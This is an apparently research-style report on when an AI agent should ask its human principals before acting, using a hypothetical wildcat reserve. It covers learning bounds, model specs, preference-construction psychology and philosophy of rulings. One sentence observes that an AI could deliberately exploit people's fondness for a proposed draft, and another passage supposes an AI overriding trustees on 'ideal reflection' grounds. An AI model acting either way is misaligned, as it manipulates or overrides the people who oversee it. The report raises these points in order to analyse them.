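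μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T,

its chance of getting through all of them. Its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor is certain to avoid one. The proof divides the possible cases into many sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another. In a small example, an agent makes 10,000 decisions spread over 100 sections, and a wrong action carries an average 0.25 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the agent asks ten times, it has to guess in at least 90 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. Those wrong guesses lead to thousands of wrong actions, which together leave it less than a one in 10,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

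The agent can do far better under four main assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy and always answers. The policy doesn't have to be perfect.
- Advice carries over to similar cases. Using the mentor's advice for case x′ in case x changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two cases, for some constant L.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn when no mistake is catastrophic.
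- The agent can tell how far a new case is from those it has already asked about.

The agent keeps a weighted list of policies the mentor might be following, and occasionally asks the mentor a question at random to update the weights. It acts on the list if the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar case, and otherwise asks first. As T grows, total regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks both go to zero. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average loss per decision go to zero, which would allow occasional catastrophes.

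An agent could avoid catastrophe and still be useless. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in a world where one action can close off others for good and nobody resets the agent. The number of questions grows no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from constant factors, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a case. The agent's shortfall in reward compared with the mentor grows at about the same rate. The next table sets the constants to 1.

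| Dimensions (n) | Questions in a million decisions | Decisions needed to average one question in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 316,000 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10 billion trillion |

The coat test for wildcats scores seven features. With n = 7, the formula gives about 420,000 questions per million cats, which is too many for a board of trustees to answer. This is an upper limit, and a real agent might need to ask far fewer. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and attribute this partly to their agent starting with no knowledge and learning only by asking. They expect that giving it data at the start could reduce the number considerably. A language model has already been trained on a large amount of text, so it should need to ask fewer questions.

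Noticing an unfamiliar case may be the harder part. The method needs a perfect measure of distance between cases, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem. The agents in the last section that predicted the wrong column without comment would have failed to notice that the case was unfamiliar.

The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If the trustees would have released captive-bred cats among the hybrids and ruined the reserve, an agent that matches them will ruin it too. And if the trustees have never thought about hybrids, they differ from a mentor with a fixed policy, who already has an answer for every case.

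### Asking first or being corrected

REVOIR, the system that weighs a question against a later correction, would draft the replacement plan for the reserve and let the trustees object. How far this reasoning extends depends on what it costs to undo a mistake. Let q be the chance that the AI's first guess is right, c the cost of either a question or a correction, and d the cost of the damage and of undoing it. Compared with getting everything right for free, the AI loses

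- c if it asks first,
- (1 − q)(c + d) if it acts first and the trustees correct it.

So the AI should ask first when d is greater than c × q/(1 − q). If its guess is as likely right as wrong, it should ask whenever undoing the mistake would be more trouble than asking. At 90 per cent confidence, undoing the mistake has to be more than nine times as much trouble, and at 99 per cent, more than 99 times.

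The AI should write a draft without asking, because undoing it loses nothing. Shutting the hybrids in pens for a month might mean a loss of 3 points if it has to be reversed, including the harm to the cats. If each question counts as a loss of 1 point, the AI should ask first when it is 50 per cent confident, but not when it is 90 per cent confident.

Releasing captive-bred cats is different, because a later correction can't reverse it. The cats scatter over a large area, so somebody would have to trap them one at a time. They also breed, and neutering kittens afterwards, as the Cairngorms team did, doesn't undo a mating with a hybrid.

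The payoffs from the first section work badly here. With a weight of 0.9 on wildcat by ancestry, if asking takes 1 point off the score, the AI would release the cats without consulting the trustees. The problem is the score of 0 for replacing the hybrids when "wildcat" means wildcat by way of life, which doesn't reflect that the trustees would have to live with the result. If we lower that score to −10, acting at once is worth 8 points and asking first is worth 8.8, so the AI asks.

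Correction also depends on people noticing what went wrong. In the draft plan with equal weights, if the trustees notice a wrong draft only half the time and the AI carries out the ones they miss, drafting is worth 6.75 points instead of 8.5, while asking first is worth 8. For a long plan, it is often better to do the reversible steps right away and ask just before the first irreversible one. The AI could survey the hybrids and prepare the pens for the captive-bred cats, then ask before anyone opens a gate.

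### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's rules for Claude, tells it to look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want, without assuming too much about what they "really" want. Claude should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". The document also warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, so Claude can't assume that stopping to ask has no downside. In one of its examples, somebody who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, and Claude can list them without asking.

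OpenAI's rules are more procedural. Its model should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid asking trivial questions. When the intent is unclear, it should give a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask where appropriate. When it acts in the world, it should lean towards caution and limit the irreversible consequences of a misunderstanding. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the same balance, in which the model fills in details itself but controls real-world side effects.

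For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The model sends one message instead of six questions, listing its plan and assumptions, including direct flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections before it books anything. In another example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model offers to archive them so that the user can get them back.

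These details come from the October 2025 text. That December, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a revision that added principles for users under 18.

Both companies' rules would probably lead an AI to ask before it neutered the hybrids, since the instruction is ambiguous and the act is permanent. The rules fit less well when no intent exists. "Protect the wildcats" may have no single most plausible interpretation, and an average, reasonable person has probably never thought about hybrid cats. OpenAI's fallback is more useful here. If doubt remains, the model should make assumptions acceptable across the plausible scenarios. On the reserve, this suggests restoring habitat.

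### Who sets the price?

All these rules depend on the AI's estimate of what a question costs, which can be too high or too low. Suppose the AI believes that a trustees' meeting costs 4 points when it costs 1. The answer about hybrids is worth 3.5 points, so the AI never asks. It therefore never learns that the trustees would have been glad to discuss the matter, and its estimate goes uncorrected. An AI that assumes asking costs nothing will ask whenever an answer might change anything, and the trustees will end up making by email the decisions they hired it to make.

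Plaut and colleagues treat the number of questions and the agent's losses as two separate targets. They note that the two could be combined, but that it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. The developer of a working system has to decide anyway. The developer can penalize questions equally for everybody, but a surgeon between operations minds an interruption more than a retired trustee with a free afternoon does. The developer may also want the product to look independent, which is a reason to penalize questions too heavily.

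The trustees know more about their own time, so they are the natural people to ask how much of a burden a question is. But if the AI guesses wrong about hybrids, gamekeepers and cat owners around the reserve may also suffer, and trustees who consider only their own time will give too much weight to the time a question takes.

The trustees may find it easier to limit the number of questions than to put a price on each one. In part of their proof, Plaut and colleagues show that if no mistake is catastrophic and the agent may ask about k of its T decisions, the upper bound on its expected mistakes grows roughly in proportion to T/k. Halving the number of questions therefore about doubles the bound. The trustees might allow the AI five questions a year, not counting questions about anything that would kill, neuter or release a cat. The AI could then send them a yearly list of the questions it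 decided not to ask and the guess it made for each. If the trustees would have wanted to make one of those decisions themselves, they can allow more questions.

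## Do people's answers report preferences or form them?

So far, this report has assumed that when the AI asks the trustees a question, it learns what they want or are about to decide. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people's answers work this way. One hypothesis is that people store preferences in memory and retrieve them when asked. The other is that people often put a preference together while answering, from the options in front of them and whatever else is on their minds. This is called preference construction, and the term also covers preferences people form while looking at options or learning about them.

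The two hypotheses make different predictions about what happens when a researcher asks the same thing again.

| The researcher… | If people retrieve the preference | If people build it while answering |
|---|---|---|
| repeats the question later | Same answer, apart from slips on close calls | The answer may change, unless the person remembers the first one |
| changes the order | No consistent shift | A shift towards whatever the order brings to mind |
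| changes the wording but not the meaning | No consistent shift | A shift towards whatever the wording emphasises |

Both hypotheses can be true of the same person. A trustee may have believed for decades that nobody should let a wild animal suffer, but have no view on how much wildcat ancestry an animal needs to count as a wildcat.

### Twenty answers to the same question

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people give the same answer when a case is repeated. They asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session of their larger study had 60 cases, and six of these came back twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make repeated cases harder to recognise. Of the 82 people who signed up,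 52 answered enough questions for the analysis.

Three of the repeated cases were easy, and over 99 per cent of all answers favoured the same patient. The other three divided people. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, supported an elderly relative and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Fifty-three per cent of the answers favoured the first patient.

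Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient that person chose more often. It averaged at least 99 per cent in each easy case and between 86 and 88 per cent in the hard ones. The lowest possible score is 50 per cent, and someone who decided 20 answers by coin toss would average about 59. Most people therefore answered the hard cases fairly consistently, though individual scores ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time in all six cases.

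People don't seem to have changed their answers through carelessness. In the case above, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. They also had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials, so accidental selections are an unlikely explanation. The number of features that differed between the patients had no clear effect.

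The stability of people's answers did depend on how close the choice was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. In the hard cases, people with a bigger gap between the two scores gave more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). We would expect this if people retrieve a preference and make mistakes when the choice is close. But the method may have produced part of the correlation, because the weights came from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated cases. Someone who kept switching would tend to get weights that gave the two patients similar scores.

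The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible cases, only slightly more than the 73 per cent for models of two different people. However, when the researchers simulated participants who applied one fixed rule without error, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89 per cent. So more than half of the apparent change from day to day could come from fitting each model to just 60 answers.

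### Prices that depend on an irrelevant number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested whether a meaningless number could change what people said they wanted. Fifty-five business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, they first said whether they would buy it for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then gave the most they would pay. Some answers led to real purchases, so the students had a reason to be truthful.

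Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The correlation between number and price was between 0.32 and 0.52 for every product. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and nearly all valued a highly rated wine above a lesser one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because the overall level of the prices was arbitrary but the prices made sense relative to each other.

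Lack of information can't easily explain the result. In a second experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second tone. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and asked others the same question about 50 cents. People then named their own price for hearing tones of various lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60, although both had just heard what they were pricing. Hearing the tone more times didn't close the gap.

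Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices instead of a single one. People know how to respond to an offer outside the range, but something irrelevant can influence their answer to an offer inside it, and that answer then becomes a precedent for later ones. Suppose a trustee would be comfortable with any threshold from 60 to 90 per cent wildcat ancestry. The AI asks whether a cat with 65 per cent counts, and the trustee says yes. To be consistent, the trustee must then accept a cat with 80 per cent. But if the AI had first asked about a cat with 85 per cent and the trustee had said no, consistency would have required rejecting the cat with 80 per cent. The AI would get consistent answers either way, and could mistake them for a report of a long-held view.

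### How well has the result held up?

Some later attempts to replicate the result failed. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment with the unpleasant tone and found a difference that could have been due to chance. *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, 2013) argues that this replication was too imprecise to count as a failure. The standardised effect was 0.26, against 0.94 in the original, but the margin of error allowed for an effect as large as 0.64. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low starting number to pull them down.

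Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran three new experiments with products and found anchoring in each. It didn't matter whether the number came from a social security card or a random draw, or whether students first recalled what they had paid for similar things. Across five studies, the average correlation between the number and the price people gave was 0.27, so the number accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in prices. Each extra dollar in the number added roughly 23 cents to the price. The effect was stronger when the numbers covered more of the range of prices people gave, which fits the idea that people start with a range and settle on a point within it.

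This effect is called anchoring, and it is larger across judgements in general. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, finds a standardised difference of 0.83 between the judgements of people shown a high number and those of people shown a low one. It also reports weaker or no effects when the number is random or people have money at stake, and both were true of the product experiments. The effect on prices therefore seems real but much smaller than the keyboard figures suggest.

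Anchoring doesn't by itself show that people build their preferences, because it also works on questions of fact. Yoon and colleagues describe a study that asked some people whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 70 miles, and others whether it is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles, before asking for its length. The median estimates were 300 and 1,500 miles, respectively. The river is about 2,320 miles long. An irrelevant number can influence people who don't know a fact as well as people who have no preference to report.

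### Coming to like what you chose

Answering a question may also change what a person wants. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s with the free-choice experiment. People rate a set of things, such as posters or music albums, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The second time, they usually rate the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. The traditional explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about having given up something good, and change their opinion to ease the discomfort.

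In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that the pattern could appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a trustee rates two plans 7 out of 10 each but likes the second slightly more. The trustee will probably choose the second, and might well rate the plans 6 and 8 afterward. The trustee's opinion hasn't changed, but the choice reflected a slight preference that the first, rough ratings had missed.

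*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) demonstrated this with simulated people whose preferences never changed. Random error in the ratings alone reproduced the classic result, including a larger shift after difficult choices than after easy ones. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi) later identified a mistake in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof, though part of the proof can be saved. The simulation doesn't depend on the proof, so the problem with the early experiments remains.

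Researchers then redesigned the experiment to remove the artefact. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 of the improved studies, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.32 to 0.49). There was no sign that publication bias explained the effect. This is the best evidence that making a choice can alter a preference.

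A choice may change later preferences only if it involves a trade-off. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, had people choose between a target lottery and another that was randomly assigned to be clearly better or clearly worse, so chance determined whether they took or rejected the target. They then made a harder choice between the target and a third lottery. People who had taken the target earlier picked it almost exactly as often as people who had rejected it. The experiment was large and used real money, so a sizeable effect is unlikely for choices of this sort, but none of the first choices involved a trade-off.

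The trustees face a painful choice between replacing the hybrids and protecting them. Kanwal and Tran (2026) report in *Constructive Alignment* that choices change preferences most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain, as the trustees' preference probably is. If they choose ancestry and are pleased a year later, that is poor evidence that they wanted it before they chose. The reasons they give may not be much better evidence. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes a taste test in which people picked their favourite jam, the experimenters secretly switched it, and the participants explained why they had chosen the jam they were given instead.

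### Order, wording and defaults

How somebody asks a question can also affect the answer. In one classic finding that Kanwal and Tran describe, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the two descriptions are equivalent. Preferences can also depend on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The wording and order of survey questions shift the results too. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference affects how it forms.

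That is probably too strong as a general rule. Wording can carry information, and a patient who hears about survival may reasonably suspect that the doctor recommends the treatment. Also, repeatedly reshuffling the features in the easy kidney cases barely changed people's answers. Shuffling seems to matter little when a person already has a clear view.

Showing options together instead of separately can reverse a preference. Ariely and colleagues recount a study of two imaginary politicians, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People who judged the politicians separately thought better of the first, but those who saw them side by side preferred the second. People can't easily tell whether 1,000 jobs is a lot without something to compare it with. A trustee who reads only that a plan would save 40 hybrids has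 the same difficulty.

A default adds a different problem, because the trustees may not answer. Suppose the AI writes, "I will restore the habitat unless you object." If nobody replies, the trustees may approve, may not care, or may not have opened the email. Even a trustee who replies may be biased towards the proposed plan. Alós-Ferrer and Granic mention one possible reason, which is that people tend to grow fonder of things simply by encountering them.

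This weakens the earlier case for sending a draft instead of a question, which assumed the trustees would accept the draft only if it matched what they wanted. If seeing the draft makes them more likely to want it, they will make fewer corrections even though the AI guessed no better, and an AI could exploit this deliberately.

### When a question isn't enough

Some questions fail because the person doesn't know enough to answer. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that AI agents should help such people form preferences instead of only asking for them. Their model of this process, CoPref, sorts a product's features into three kinds, using labels from information economics.

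| Kind of feature | What the person needs | Shopping example | Possible example on the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Price | How much the AI may spend |
| Experience | Examples to react to | Sequins on a jumper | How a fence would look across the glen |
| Credence | A technical explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Whether 75 per cent ancestry is enough |

A simulated CoPref user begins with opinions about only a few features. At each turn, the agent can ask a question, show examples or explain something. If the agent chooses the right action for a feature, the user forms a lasting preference about it. Asking about an experience or credence feature has no effect, however well the agent words the question.

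To test this idea, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. Each person faced questions about ten features, such as material and neckline, and could either answer or ask for examples or an explanation. Nobody answered all ten unaided. Eleven people treated the features as a mixture of all three kinds, and the other 14 asked only for examples or only for explanations. Apart from gender, no feature was the same kind for everybody.

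People went on to state a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after reading an explanation. The figures are encouraging, but the researchers counted any written preference as a success. Some people might have written one when asked a second time, even without help, and the figures don't measure how many would give the same answer a week later. The study is therefore better evidence that people lack ready answers than that their eventual answers will last.

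The same researchers built a benchmark, CoShop, in which an agent helps a simulated CoPref user find a particular garment, film or book. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, judging only by the features they have learned to care about, and the attempt succeeds if they pick the target. An item of clothing has about 37 relevant features on average, and only about six of them are search features, so an agent can make little progress by asking questions alone.

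None of the five models that Saracay and colleagues tested succeeded more than 56 per cent of the time in any of the three product areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could clearly search the catalogue, since it found the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when it had the user's full preferences at the start, but it succeeded only 27.6 per cent of the time after a conversation. Agents often omitted important features from their recommendations or described them wrongly, and they taught users too little about what to look for. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions, a strategy better suited to users who already know what they want.

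CoPref gives each simulated user a target item from the start, even though it describes preferences as constructed. The user's preferred value for every feature is whatever the target has. If the target is a lyocell shirt, an explanation of fabrics can only lead the user to prefer lyocell. A trustee simulated this way would likewise have a verdict on hybrids from the start, and would discover it when the AI explained the genetics. The model captures people discovering preferences they already have, but not forming new ones. If the trustee were forming a preference, two accurate explanations, one starting with ancestry and one with behaviour, might lead the same trustee to different verdicts.

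Saracay and colleagues acknowledge two other simplifications. Their simulated users need only one suitable example or explanation for each feature and never change their minds. The agents failed to help even these users, and real people are probably harder to help.

### Saying and choosing

If people can't always say what they want, an agent might learn more from what they choose. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two. They had 267 people each make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received the instructions. Both then predicted that person's choices in 13 new but similar pairs of lotteries.

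The copy with the choices was right 74 per cent of the time and the copy with the instructions 71 per cent. The gap is small, but two past choices were enough to match a written prompt. About half of the participants communicated better through choices, a quarter through instructions, and the rest equally well through both. When participants had to pick one of the two copies to act for them, they did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one.

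Participants' words and choices disagreed mainly because people had trouble describing their preferences, not because they had none. Prompts that an AI wrote on their behalf predicted their decisions about as well as their choices did. Ellis and Huang also found that the gap between prompts and choices nearly disappeared for people whose own prompts resembled the AI's. So it was usually possible to describe a person's preferences informatively in words.

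Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who said which qualities mattered to them in an AI's answers and then rated 29,347 answers. People who said they cared about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other people considered strong on it, but not to answers that scored well on a computed measure of it. Concrete requests were more informative about how people rated answers. People who asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, put less weight on length in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers put more weight on it.

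Some differences between people were stable, especially how much they liked length. But people had a median of six conversations, which was too few to estimate anyone's tastes well. Personal information improved Chen and colleagues' predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11. So even a stable preference can be nearly useless to an agent that has seen little of the person.

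Neither study shows how the preferences arose. Someone who forms a preference anew each time, in the same way and from the same considerations, will be as predictable as someone who recalls an existing one. The trustees present a simpler problem, because they have never made a choice about hybrids that the AI could learn from.

### Which preferences look stored?

People seem to have a ranking before they are asked when one option is better in most of the ways they care about. They hardly ever changed their minds about the easy kidney cases, and a random number didn't stop them from valuing the better wine more. They can also usually say what they want on simple, familiar matters such as price or size. The reserve's trustees would probably say that restoring habitat is better than doing nothing, however the AI phrased the question.

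Exact amounts look much more like something people form when asked. So do preferences about features they have only just heard of, and perhaps part of what they feel about an option after choosing it over another they also liked. Hard trade-offs fall somewhere in between. In the kidney study, people answered the hard cases far more consistently than they would have by chance, but most of them sometimes changed their answers.

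The important question for the trustees is of the kind on which people's preferences are least settled. They may be sure that both ancestry and a wild way of life matter, yet not know how much of one they would give up for the other. If an AI asks them to weight each, they will probably give a number, and their later answers may well agree with it. But that number could still have come from the first example the AI happened to use.

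### What changing answers can't show

Two trustees could have identical records for different reasons, each saying "ancestry" in eight conversations out of ten and "way of life" in the other two. The first has a settled preference for ancestry but misjudges the question a fifth of the time. The second has no settled view and says "ancestry" whenever the last thing they read was the captive breeders' newsletter, which is four times out of five.

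The difference affects what the AI should do next. With the first trustee, it can ask five times and take the majority answer, which will be right about 94 per cent of the time if the mistakes are independent. With the second, asking again only improves its estimate of how often the newsletter arrives. Keswani and colleagues similarly distinguish noise in a person's responses from noise in the preferences themselves, but they do so in simulations, where the programmers knew which kind they had added.

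The small-improvement test could help. Adding a vet to one plan should end most of the wavering if the two plans are nearly tied, but not if the trustees face a hard choice. Researchers could run the same test on the kidney cases by giving one patient an extra year of life and checking whether the answers stop changing. The test wouldn't identify the reader of the newsletter, though, who might never notice the vet.

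Steady answers are ambiguous too, because a trustee who remembers saying "ancestry" in March may say it again in April to be consistent. The AI therefore learns most about the effects of order and wording the first time it asks. It could ask each trustee separately before they confer, naming ancestry first to half and way of life first to the rest. If nearly everyone chose whichever reading came first, they probably had no firm view beforehand. But on a board of six, if order had no effect and each trustee was equally likely to choose either reading, at least five would still choose the one named first by chance about one time in nine.

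## If an answer settles an open question, what gives it authority?

Suppose the AI asks the trustees whether hybrids count as wildcats, and none of them has ever had a view. They discuss it and reply that hybrids do count. The AI should presumably now leave the hybrids where they are, yet it doesn't seem to have learned anything that was already true before the discussion.

Philosophers could explain the answer's authority in at least three ways. The trustees may have reported a fact after all, perhaps about what they would want on ideal reflection. They may have made a ruling, as a judge does when the law leaves a case open. Or they may have created a new reason by committing themselves to one kind of cat. These accounts differ on whether the trustees can get the answer wrong and whether anyone else could give it for them.

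### What the trustees would want on reflection

The philosopher Peter Railton held that what is good for a person is, roughly, what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want the actual person to want. Similarly, there could be a fact about what the trustees would say about hybrids if they knew all the genetics and reasoned without error. The AI would then face ordinary uncertainty about that fact, and its earlier calculations would apply unchanged.

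The trustees' actual reply would lose much of its authority, though, because it would only be evidence of what their ideal versions would say. An AI that knew more about cats than the trustees did, and had a good model of how they think, might work that out better than they could. If it disagreed with them, this account would give it no reason to defer. But the trustees would have a serious complaint if the AI kept trapping hybrids and told them they had misjudged what they would want on reflection.

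There may also be no ideal verdict. In a 1902 definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Sanders Peirce calls a statement vague when it is uncertain whether the speaker would have included some case even if he had thought of it, because his own habits of language are unsettled. If the trustees are like Peirce's speaker, even the question of what they would have said about hybrids has no answer. Their verdict might also depend on the order in which they heard the facts, and there may be no ideal order. There would be a fact to report only if every reasonable way of reaching a verdict gave the same result.

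An AI can also give up on finding a fact too soon. The question "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" has an answer, even though it sounds unanswerable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anyone can find the tail by tracing down from the rib cage. Similarly, the trustees may all want wildcats in the glens in a hundred years, and a good population forecast might show that only one plan would achieve that.

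### A ruling within limits

In 1961 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described what happens when a rule has to be applied to a case nobody foresaw. Suppose a park bans vehicles. The ban clearly covers an ordinary car, but the people who made it never thought about a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the open texture of law, borrowing Waismann's term. He thought lawmakers can't avoid it because they can't foresee every case, which leaves their own aim partly unsettled. The people who made the park rule wanted quiet, but they never decided how much of the children's fun they would give up for it. When the toy car turns up, somebody has to choose, and that choice makes the original aim more definite and incidentally settles what "vehicle" means in that rule.

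The trustees are in nearly the same position. They wanted wildcats, but never decided how much wild living they would give up for pure ancestry. On Hart's account, their answer has authority because they run the reserve, just as a judge's ruling has authority because of the judge's office. A zoologist with no role at the reserve might reason better about hybrids, but couldn't settle the question. The trustees' authority also has limits. A judge can't rule that an ordinary car isn't a vehicle, and Hart expected judges in open cases to act on general reasons, as a conscientious legislator would.

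The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied to Hart that a right answer nearly always exists, even when good lawyers disagree about it. A rule's wording may not settle a case, but the law also contains principles. A judge should look for the principles that best fit and justify the earlier decisions and apply them to the new case. Otherwise, Dworkin argued, one side would lose under a law that the judge had invented after the event.

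Under Dworkin's method, the AI would consult the trustees' records. If the trustees have spent years paying to neuter village tomcats, defining "wildcat" by ancestry better explains their spending. If nearly all the money has gone into woodland, defining it by way of life explains the spending better. The AI should do this research whichever theory is right, because it may find an answer. Dworkin's worry about fairness also has some force here, since donors gave money for "wildcats" on some understanding of the word. But Dworkin expected ties between interpretations to be rare because a modern legal system contains so many statutes and decisions. A reserve with a one-line instruction and a few years of minutes has far less material, so a tie is much more likely.

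Even if Dworkin is right, the trustees' answer can still be binding. Hart used the example of a game with an official scorer. The scorer's ruling is final, but it can be wrong, because the game has a scoring rule other than "whatever the scorer says". In the same way, the AI could follow the trustees' ruling while telling them that their minutes support a different answer.

### Creating a reason by commitment

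Ruth Chang offers the third account, which describes how two options are related when, as the small-improvement test showed is possible, neither is better and they aren't equal. If one option is better, the difference in value has a size and favours that option. If the options are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference isn't zero but favours neither. According to *Hard Choices*, this can happen when options are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall. A few captive-bred cats with pure ancestry and a glen full of thriving hybrids could be an example.

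When options are on a par, the facts about them don't determine which to choose. Chang calls the reasons that come from such facts "given reasons", and argues that people can add "will-based reasons". Somebody choosing between philosophy and law can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, which then counts for more. That person may now have most reason to become a philosopher, while a friend in the same position who commits to financial security has most reason to become a lawyer. The alternative is to drift, which means choosing an option without committing to any feature of it, perhaps because it is the easiest or will please your parents. Chang considers both responses rational, but only committing creates a new reason. Committing can't justify a clearly worse option, because it works only within the limits that the given reasons set.

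The trustees might commit to having cats that live free in the glens, or they might approve the AI's draft just to finish the meeting. The AI would receive the same email either way. If somebody later offered a better-funded replacement plan, a commitment would give the trustees a reason to keep the hybrids. Without one, they would face the hard choice again. The AI should therefore ask what they want to stand for as well as which plan they prefer.

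Many philosophers find it hard to see how an act of will could create a reason, and Chang grants in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that such powers seem mysterious. One argument for them in *Hard Choices* is that without them, being rational would only mean discovering and obeying reasons, and people would have no part in determining how they should live. That may explain why we would like to have such powers, but it is weak evidence that we do. Chang treats a commitment as purely an act of will, and Schaab (2019) argues in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint* that this view therefore cannot explain why a commitment should carry any weight. The objection is more pressing because Chang allows that a person can undo a commitment a moment after making it.

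Chang's account is also hard to apply to a board, because she treats commitment as a "solo" activity that doesn't depend on anyone else's recognition. If the trustees vote four to two for the hybrids, two of them haven't committed to the hybrids. A split vote isn't a problem for Hart's account, because a majority ruling is the court's ruling. Hart's account fits the trustees better, though Chang's seems to fit a person deciding how to live.

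### A question about the word and a question about the cats

The hybrids could be a case of vagueness, parity or both, and Chang thinks the difference affects what an answer can settle. *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* offers a test. If it is vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald, people can simply declare that he is, and nothing is left to argue about. But if you can't decide between careers in banking and interior design, you still have to work out how they compare after declaring that banking is better. Chang calls this unsettled question "resolutional remainder" and takes it as a sign that a hard case isn't just a vague one.

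Suppose the trustees toss a coin and declare that "wildcat" includes hybrids. That would settle which cats the AI includes in its annual count, but the trustees still wouldn't know whether saving the hybrids is worth losing the chance to establish cats of pure ancestry. An answer to "Do hybrids count?" may therefore settle what the word means without settling what to do with the cats, so the AI should ask directly whether the trustees want it to replace the hybrids or protect them.

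In *Against metaphysics by fiat*, Zeller (2025) doubts that a coin toss can settle even the question about the word. A man with thinning hair resembles clearly bald men in some ways and clearly hairy men in others. Each resemblance is a reason for classifying him one way, and a declaration doesn't remove either reason. Zeller cites experiments in which people classified patches running from orange to yellow. People who started at the orange end could classify a patch as yellow when people who started at the yellow end did not. Zeller takes this as evidence that similarity guides people's judgements and gives them reasons, though it also shows how easily the order of cases affects those judgements.

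Zeller does allow a declaration to settle an open case when the speaker has authority over the rule. If nobody has decided whether a ball on the goal line counts as a goal, the person in charge of the rules can decide that it does. The trustees have that authority over their own instruction, but not over English or Scots law. If Zeller is right, Chang loses one argument for treating hard cases as different from vague ones, but the AI would still need answers to both questions.

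### Machines that stop and ask

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang turns this theory into a proposal for designing AI. A machine may toss a coin when it faces uncertainty, when its options can't be compared, or when a vague concept leaves it unclear what to do, but it should never settle a hard choice that way and should pass it to a person instead.

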